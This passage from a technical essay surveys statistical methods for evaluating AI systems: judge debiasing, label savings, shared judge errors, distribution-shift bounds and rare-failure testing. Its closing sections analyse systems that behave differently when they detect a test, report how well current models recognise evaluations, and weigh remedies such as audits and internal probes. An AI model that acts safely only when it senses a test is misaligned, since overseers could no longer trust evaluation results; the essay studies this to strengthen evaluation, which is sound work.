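*b*² > [*L*² · *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*R* + (1 − *L*)² · *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/(1 − *R*)] / (*R*(1 − *R*))

where *R* is the model's true failure rate. For *R* = 5%, the left side is 0.72 and the right side 1.23, so this judge would make the test weaker. With a specificity of 0.99 instead of 0.95, the sides would be 0.79 and 0.56, and it would help.

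According to the abstract, the test controls the error rate in finite samples, but the theorem allows the rate to exceed its limit by an amount that shrinks only as the samples grow. The researchers acknowledge that the approximation may fail with very few labels or when failures are rare, a case that needs separate treatment. In their experiments, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually detected safe models more often than their own test did. Their test has the advantage of reporting the judge's error rates, which helps when choosing a judge or planning a sample. But choosing the judge requires separate labels, because picking the one that looks best on the test's own labels raises the risk of passing an unsafe model.

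### The limit on savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no debiasing method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

The variance formula in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. Let *r* be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. With unlimited verdicts, methods such as PPI++ multiply the variance of a labels-only estimate by 1 − *r*², so *n* labels give the same precision as *n*/(1 − *r*²) labels would without the judge. Halving the number of labels needed for a given precision therefore requires an *r*² of one half.

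Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and a judge makes 100 mistakes in grading them. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 100 wrong answers and its mistakes are all rejections of right ones. Every answer it accepts is then right, but so are half of the 200 it rejects, and the evaluator still has to find out how many. Here *r*² is 0.44, and each label is as informative as 1.8 labels used without the judge. That figure approaches 2 as the model approaches perfection, if the judge continues to make as many mistakes as the model. If the judge still caught every wrong answer but rejected only ten right ones, each label would be as informative as about ten.

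The condition matters because developers often want to evaluate a new model that is better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were even smaller than the limit. GPT-4's toxicity verdicts, which Chen and colleagues used to set bounds on prevalence, had an *r*² of 0.41 with the experts' labels, so combining the two would have reduced the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 1.7.

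### Saving more labels with assumptions

An evaluator may need even fewer labels after making some assumptions about the judges. Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. They choose the values that make the labels and verdicts most probable while keeping the error rates within set limits. These limits can come from outside knowledge, but in the experiments they came from the labels, as ranges with a 75% probability of containing the true rates.

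On data about toxic comments and unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which is roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and setting limits within each group raised the reduction to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

If the limits exclude the judge's true error rates, the estimate will be biased, and more data won't remove the bias. When failures are rare, the false alarm rate matters most. If 5% of answers fail, a small mistake in that rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal mistake in the judge's sensitivity. The method suits an evaluator who has few labels and good reasons for the limits, but PPI++ is safer for one who has many labels.

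*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that the scores of several classifiers follow different patterns for right and wrong labels. Its procedure resembles Dawid and Skene's algorithm, but it uses each classifier's probabilities rather than its yes/no answers, and labelled items keep their labels throughout. With 20 labels and 1,000 unlabelled items, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points across five tasks, including predicting hospital admissions and detecting toxic comments, compared with 3.4 points for the best competing method.

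The error was 5.6 times smaller than with the 20 labels alone, a reduction that would normally take several hundred labels. The advantage fell to 3.0 times with 50 labels and 1.6 times with 100. It was also smaller for classifiers built on language models, at 2.3 times across all the measures. These savings do not contradict the limit of one half, because they depend on assumptions about the scores that PPI++ does not make. The procedure gives an unlabelled item as much weight as a labelled one, so 20 labels may be too few to correct a mistake that all the classifiers share. It also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population.

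A few labels can make such assumptions matter less. Albert and Dodd's *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008), which followed their warning about models of dependence, supposes that a fraction of the cases have a gold standard result. According to the US National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, they found that even a small percentage of such cases makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

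In the constructed panel of ten judges, the unanimous verdicts fell on either easy answers or traps. Five labels drawn at random from those verdicts would almost certainly show which. The judges would be right on all five if the answers were easy, but the chance of that would be about 1 in 400 if they were traps. Labels drawn only from the disagreements would not distinguish the two cases.

Labels also make weak judges useful. If labels show that a judge is right only 30% of the time on yes/no items, the evaluator can reverse its verdicts, making it as informative as a judge that is right 70% of the time. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) used half of each of four benchmarks as labelled data to combine 38 to 174 judges into a probability that one answer was better than another. Using only the five most accurate judges increased the average penalty for misplaced confidence by 19% to 123%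 compared with using them all. This result required at least 175 labels, and before the final calibration step, dropping weak judges could improve accuracy. The advice to keep every judge therefore applies to evaluators who need a trustworthy probability for each item and have enough labels to calibrate it.

### Labels that share the judges' mistakes

All these methods treat the labels as correct, but labels can be wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of yes/no items and the labels are right on 95%. If their errors are independent, the judge will match 86% of the labels. The judge will match 95% if every wrong label repeats one of its mistakes, and 85% if none does. Collecting more labels from the same source will not show which case applies.

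Shared mistakes are the most worrying case because they make the judge look better than it is. They are likely if the people who write the labels consult a similar model or share the judge's taste for a certain style. In *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, Sunkavalli (2026) asks whether an evaluator can measure this shared error. Sunkavalli treats each judge's numerical score as the sum of the item's true quality, an error that all the judges share, and an error of the judge's own. A set of reference scores, called an anchor, may also contain some of the shared error.

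With at least two judges and two anchors, covariances are enough to separate quality from shared error. Let *K* be the covariance between two judges, *P* the covariance between the two anchors, and *M*₁ and *M*₂ the covariances of the judges with each anchor. Then

variance of quality = (*KP* − *M*₁*M*₂) / (*K* + *P* − *M*₁ − *M*₂)

For example, if *K* = 1.8, *P* = 1.1, *M*₁ = 1.2 and *M*₂ = 1.4, the variance of quality is 0.3/0.3 = 1. Subtracting it from *K* leaves 0.8 for the judges' shared error. Subtracting it from *M*₁ and *M*₂ leaves 0.2 and 0.4. A clean anchor would leave zero, so both anchors contain some of that error.

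The usual alternative is to trust one anchor and use it to check the other. In Sunkavalli's simulations, the second anchor's error had a correlation of 0.5 with the judges' shared error. The estimate of this correlation was 0.502 when the trusted anchor was clean. When the trusted anchor's own correlation was 0.6, the estimate fell to −0.002, so the contaminated second anchor appeared clean.

The new formula avoids that mistake only if its model of the scores is right. The model implies that every pair of judges has the same covariance, which the evaluator can check with three or more judges. Sunkavalli tested two real panels, one of three people rating 431 stories and one of six language models from different providers scoring 499 answers, and both failed the check. When the formula was applied to the six models with artificial anchors whose contamination was set at 0, 0.4 and 0.7, it gave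 estimates of 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03. The first estimate makes an uncontaminated anchor look heavily contaminated, and the last is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. No real panel has yet passed the check, so the method remains unproven outside simulations.

Some contamination would pass every check. If all the judges use the same prompt and it misleads them in the same way, an evaluator cannot use their scores to separate that error from the rest. If judges and anchors all use rating scales such as 1 to 5, contamination of 0.3 and of 0.8 can fit the same data, and more anchors of that kind do not help. An evaluator who suspects shared mistakes therefore needs labels from a source unlikely to repeat them. For example, the evaluator could run a program to see whether it works instead of asking another reader whether it looks correct.

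## Extending a claim to inputs that were not tested

An evaluator who runs every program in a random sample knows almost exactly how many of them work, but those results support a claim only about the population the sample came from. People usually want to know how a system will do next year, for other users, or on tasks nobody has tried. Its performance in those cases may differ from the test result because the population has changed, because the failures that matter are too rare to show up in the test, or because the system behaves differently when it can detect that it is being tested.

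### The same data, two accuracies

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even unlimited labelled items from an old population and unlimited unlabelled items from a new one are not enough to work out how accurate an arbitrary classifier is on the new items. The evaluator also needs assumptions that fix how likely each label is for each new input. If two different sets of likelihoods both fit the data and the assumptions, a classifier that outputs yes wherever the first set makes yes more likely than the second does, and no wherever it makes yes less likely, is more accurate under the first set. The evaluator cannot tell from the data which set is right, and so cannot tell how accurate that classifier is.

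For example, suppose a spam filter flags every message that contains a link. The evaluator has labels for 1,000 old messages. Of 1,000 new messages, 480 contain a link, and nobody has labelled them. Here are two ways to fill in the missing labels:

| | Old messages | New messages, covariate shift | New messages, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link, spam | 450 | 360 | 270 |
| Link, legitimate | 150 | 120 | 210 |
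| No link, spam | 50 | 65 | 30 |
| No link, legitimate | 350 | 455 | 490 |
| Filter's accuracy | 80% | 81.5% | 76% |

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each label for a given input stays the same. Here, 75% of messages with links and 12.5% of those without are still spam. Under label shift, the mix of labels changes but each class still looks the same. Spam has become rarer, but 90% of spam and 30% of legitimate messages still contain links. The evaluator sees 480 messages with links in either case, but the filter's accuracy has risen under covariate shift and fallen under label shift. If neither assumption holds, perhaps because spammers have stopped using links, the filter's accuracy on the new messages could be anything from 0% to 100%.

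Hui and Walter's method for two tests in two populations relies on a form of label shift, and so does correcting a judge's score with error rates borrowed from another model. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method, including their own, can be right under both kinds of shift. Their method sets a cutoff on the classifier's confidence so that the share of old items above the cutoff equals the accuracy on those items. It then uses the share of new items above the same cutoff as the predicted accuracy. In their experiments, these predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, so the changes in those datasets must have suited the method.

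### A critic trained to disagree

Predictions of this kind can be close on average and still be too optimistic most of the time. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, looked for an upper limit on the error rate instead. A model's error rate is its rate of disagreement with the true labels, so its error on new inputs equals its error on old ones plus the change in that disagreement. Nobody can observe the change without new labels. The researchers therefore train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on old inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. If the true labels do not produce a larger change than the critic does, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

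new error ≤ old error + (critic's disagreement on new inputs − on old inputs) + √((*n* + 4*m*) ln(1/δ) / (2*nm*))

where *n* is the number of old items and *m* the number of new ones. Suppose the model errs on 10% of 5,000 old items, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of those and on 35% of 5,000 new items. The error on new inputs is then at most 10% + 30%, plus a margin of 4.8 points for 99% confidence, so the model's accuracy is at least 55%.

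The method works only if the critic is neither too free nor too restricted. A critic that could follow any rule might agree with the model on every old input and disagree on every new one, which would make the limit useless. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only simple critics, which apply a linear rule to the model's internal features or to its final scores. They assume that the true labels disagree with the model no more than the worst simple rule that fits the old data.

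This assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error, so the "almost" in the title is doing a lot of work. Its advantage is that an evaluator can see when it is likely to fail. Some training methods, called domain-adversarial, deliberately make old and new inputs look alike inside the network. The critic then has little to work with, even if the model is often wrong. The results on 11 image datasets show the effect:

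| Method | Average gap between estimate and truth | Cases in which it did not overstate accuracy | The same, after domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence cutoff | 6.7 points | 30% | 18% |
| Critic using final scores | 15.0 points | 99% | 75% |
| Critic using all features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |

The gaps in the second column are for models without domain-adversarial training. The safest version is much less precise. An evaluator of language models would have to check whether the same pattern holds for text.

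A later result weakens the version that uses final scores. Training needs a smooth measure of success, which a count of disagreements is not, so researchers train the critic on a substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) that with more than two classes, a critic can do as well as possible on the existing substitutes and still disagree with the model less than it could. Rosenfeld and Garg's substitute compares the critic's score for the model's chosen class with its average score for the others, but the critic disagrees whenever it scores any other class higher. If the critic disagrees too little, the limit on the error rate will be too low and may be false.

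Marchant and colleagues proposed a substitute without this flaw. It found the largest disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and dataset. At high confidence levels, though, the limits from both substitutes failed more often than they should have. The two substitutes are equivalent when there are only two classes, so the new one makes no difference for yes/no verdicts.

### No failures in *n* trials

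Even if the population stays the same, a test may be too small to rule out rare failures. Suppose a system fails on each input with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This "rule of three" is the upper end of a binomial interval with no failures. A hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes just under 3 million trials, all successful. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million.

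Each trial also needs a trusted verdict on whether the system failed. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* lists two assumptions behind such calculations: the checker reports a failure if and only if there was one, and each test case comes up as often as it would in real use. The first assumption rules out most automated judges. If a judge that detects only 80% of failures flags none in *n* trials, the limit is 3.75/*n* instead of 3/*n*, and the evaluator needs labelled failures to establish the 80% figure.

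Repeated or similar trials also provide less evidence. If three million trials consist of 300,000 prompts, each run ten times with the same result, the limit is one in 100,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation and still get a cautious limit.

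Engineers have faced this problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for 1.1 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce the first failure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests that a likely goal for self-driving cars is one fatal event per 10 billion miles. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 30 billion miles without a fatal event.

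Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data on six programs to fit the decline in each program's failure rate as its bugs were removed, then extended the trend to the required rate. For one program, the trend reached that rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would have taken 340,000 years.

Running two separately written programs side by side would reduce the testing needed, but only if the evaluator could justify assuming that their failures are independent. If they are, and each program fails once in 1,000 inputs, they fail together once in a million, and a few thousand trials would be enough to check each program. But testing independence directly means looking for joint failures, which again takes the 3 million trials. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even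 programs written in complete isolation fail together because some inputs are harder than others. The same is true of judges. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program independently fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each still fails once in 1,000 inputs, but they fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if all their failures were independent.

### What earlier evidence can add

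If the test alone is too short, the rest of the confidence has to come from what the evaluator knew before it. Littlewood and Strigini work this out with Bayes' rule. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees a system run for *t*₀ hours without failing should put the chance that it survives another *t* hours at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another *t*₀ hours is therefore one half. For example, a thousand hours without failure justify only 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be free of failure.

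Prior belief enters the formula as extra hours. In the simplest case, *t*₀ becomes *t*₀ + *b*, where *b* is the number of failure-free hours the observer credits to the system in advance. To conclude after a 1,000-hour test that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the observer must credit it with 999,000 hours before the test, so the test contributes almost nothing to the conclusion.

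A good record with similar products is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a development method has met its target in all *n* earlier projects and the observer had no prior opinion, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing the target. Even this assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity for software.

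One kind of prior evidence can help much more. Looking back in Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, the same researchers argue that careful design and proof are evidence that a program has no faults at all, not that its failure rate is below some particular number. The difference matters a great deal. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a program is perfect and has no idea how often it fails if it isn't. After *n* trials without failure, the chance of a failure on the next trial is at most

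(0.1 / 0.9) × 1 / (*en*), where *e* ≈ 2.718

because a faulty program that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails rarely is unlikely to fail now. About 41,000 trials bring this chance below one in a million. An evaluator who thinks every failure rate equally likely at the start would need about a million.

However, the 90% needs justification, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. The approach suits a short program that someone has verified, but it is of little use for a large language model, because few people would assign any appreciable probability to such a model never making a mistake.

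Littlewood and Strigini also deny others' claim that they set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers can now simulate far more trials than in 1993, but it is then uncertain whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that checks the results is correct. Producing 3 million answers with a language model may be easy, but deciding which of them are failures takes a trusted verdict on each one.

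### When a system can tell that it is in a test

All these calculations assume that a system treats an input in the same way in a test as in use. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examines what an evaluator can conclude without that assumption. The paper is about alignment, meaning whether a model acts on the objectives its developers intended, but the reasoning applies equally to accuracy. It rests on three assumptions:

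1. The evaluator sees only the system's responses in a limited set of interactions.
2. The responses may depend on a signal *z*, which is anything in the context that is more common in tests than in use, or less common. It might be the format of a question or an unusually tidy set of files.
3. The possible explanations of the system's behavior are rich enough to include two that predict the same responses throughout the tests but different ones elsewhere.

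Write π(response | history, *z*) for the chance of a response under one explanation. The chance of a complete test record is then

P(record) = Σ P(*z* | test) × ∏ P(input | history) × π(response | history, *z*)

where the sum runs over the possible signals and the product over the steps of the interaction. The first two factors depend on the test and not on the explanation, and by the third assumption π is the same for both explanations throughout the test. Every record is therefore equally likely under both, and no way of scoring the records can tell them apart.

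The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, because tests cannot distinguish two explanations that agree on every test. This would be true even without the signal, since any finite set of tests leaves some inputs untried. The signal matters because it makes the usual remedy of testing more inputs ineffective. A system that fails on 5% of inputs will probably fail somewhere in a random sample of a few hundred, whichever inputs it fails on. But if it fails only when *z* is absent, and *z* is present in every test, a larger sample of tests will not reveal the failures.

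Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping on lava. Visible guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails.

| Failure rate in 100,000 runs | In tests | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
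| Agent that depends on guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

An evaluator who had only the test results would put the second agent's failure rate below 0.015% with 95% confidence. One who also knew that half of real use has no guardrails, and assumed nothing about how the agent behaves without them, could say only that the failure rate in real use was between about 0% and 50%, a range that does contain the true figure.

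The argument does not require the system to have a motive. An agent that never learned to navigate without guardrails could produce the same test results. The error can go in either direction, because a system that does worse in tests than in use will look less capable than it is.

### How well models recognize tests

The more the context reveals about whether a system is being tested, the more its behavior can differ between tests and real use. Santos-Grueiro shows that if the signal carries *I* natural units of information about whether the system is in a test, the probability of any response can differ between tests and use by at most √(2*I*). Detection accuracy gives a simpler bound. If the best possible detector, given an equal mix of tests and real use, could tell them apart only 55% of the time, failure rates could differ by at most 10 percentage points. That might be good enough for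 a claim of 80% accuracy, but not for a claim of one failure in a million, which would require the detector to be right no more than 50.00005% of the time.

Current models do far better than that. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of interactions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each model family from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. A score of 0.89 means that some cutoff flags at least 53 percentage points more of the tests than of the real records, so a limit based only on how well a model can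 distinguish tests from real use still allows very large changes in behavior between them.

These scores depend on several choices that have little to do with the models' ability:

- The wording of the questions matters. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the likely motive behind records from two benchmarks, it called at most 5% of them tests. When they asked about the records' origin, it called more than 89% of the same records tests.
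- The model that wrote a record matters too. Every model judged records written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, and the writer's identity accounted for 11% of the variation in scores on real records.
- Ordinary chats made up 76% of the test records but only 56% of the real ones. A rule that called every chat a test would have scored about 0.60 without recognizing anything.

The real records also came from public collections, which may not resemble the traffic that any one company sees.

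More fundamentally, the models were asked directly about being tested. A model that recognizes a test when asked might not notice one unprompted, or act on it if it did. Li and colleagues treat the models' scores as an upper limit on what models would notice by themselves, provided that the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified. They also cite reports that models sometimes mention unprompted that they might be in a test. In one set of safety tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning did so in up to a third of runs.

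### What would weaken the argument

The most direct remedy is to take the tests from real use. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed removing the last response from a real conversation and having the new model write a replacement. The user's messages are then real, but the earlier responses still come from another model. When Li and colleagues replaced more of the conversation, up to the last nine messages, the original writer's identity still explained between 8% and 11% of the variation in how test-like the records seemed. Regenerating the end of a record therefore leaves some trace of where it came from, although this result does not show that a model would behave differently in such conversations.

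An audit of finished work avoids the problem more completely. If the evaluator chooses which interactions to label after the system has responded, nothing in the input can reveal which ones will be checked, and the random audits used to correct a judge's score work without modification. But the system must already be in use, so some of its failures will have real consequences. A limited trial may also have features that a system can detect, such as a small group of users or extra monitoring, so good behavior there would not establish how the system will behave after a general release.

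An evaluator could also deny that the set of explanations is as rich as the third assumption requires. A system too simple to respond to its context could not behave differently in tests. One might argue too that training favors simple rules, and that a rule with a special case for tests is more complicated than one without. Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary training does not reliably exclude such special cases. This fairly answers the claim that they are impossible, but it does not show how often they arise. An evaluator with good evidence that they are rare would be justified in relying on that evidence.

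Evidence from inside the model can also distinguish between explanations that predict the same responses, if the computations behind those responses differ. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could tell test prompts from prompts typical of real use, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. Li and colleagues cite other experiments in which researchers altered this internal signal and the models' safety-related behavior changed, which is evidence that some models act on it.

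Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools can guarantee anything. A classifier of internal activity may be responding to the topic or format of a prompt, just as earlier unsupervised methods picked up the word "Banana" instead of the sentiment of a review. Even a classifier that correctly detects whether a model has recognized a test cannot show what the model would have done otherwise. To find that out, an evaluator would have to change the internal signal and see whether the answers change. The evaluator would then need reason to believe that the altered model behaves as the original does in use.
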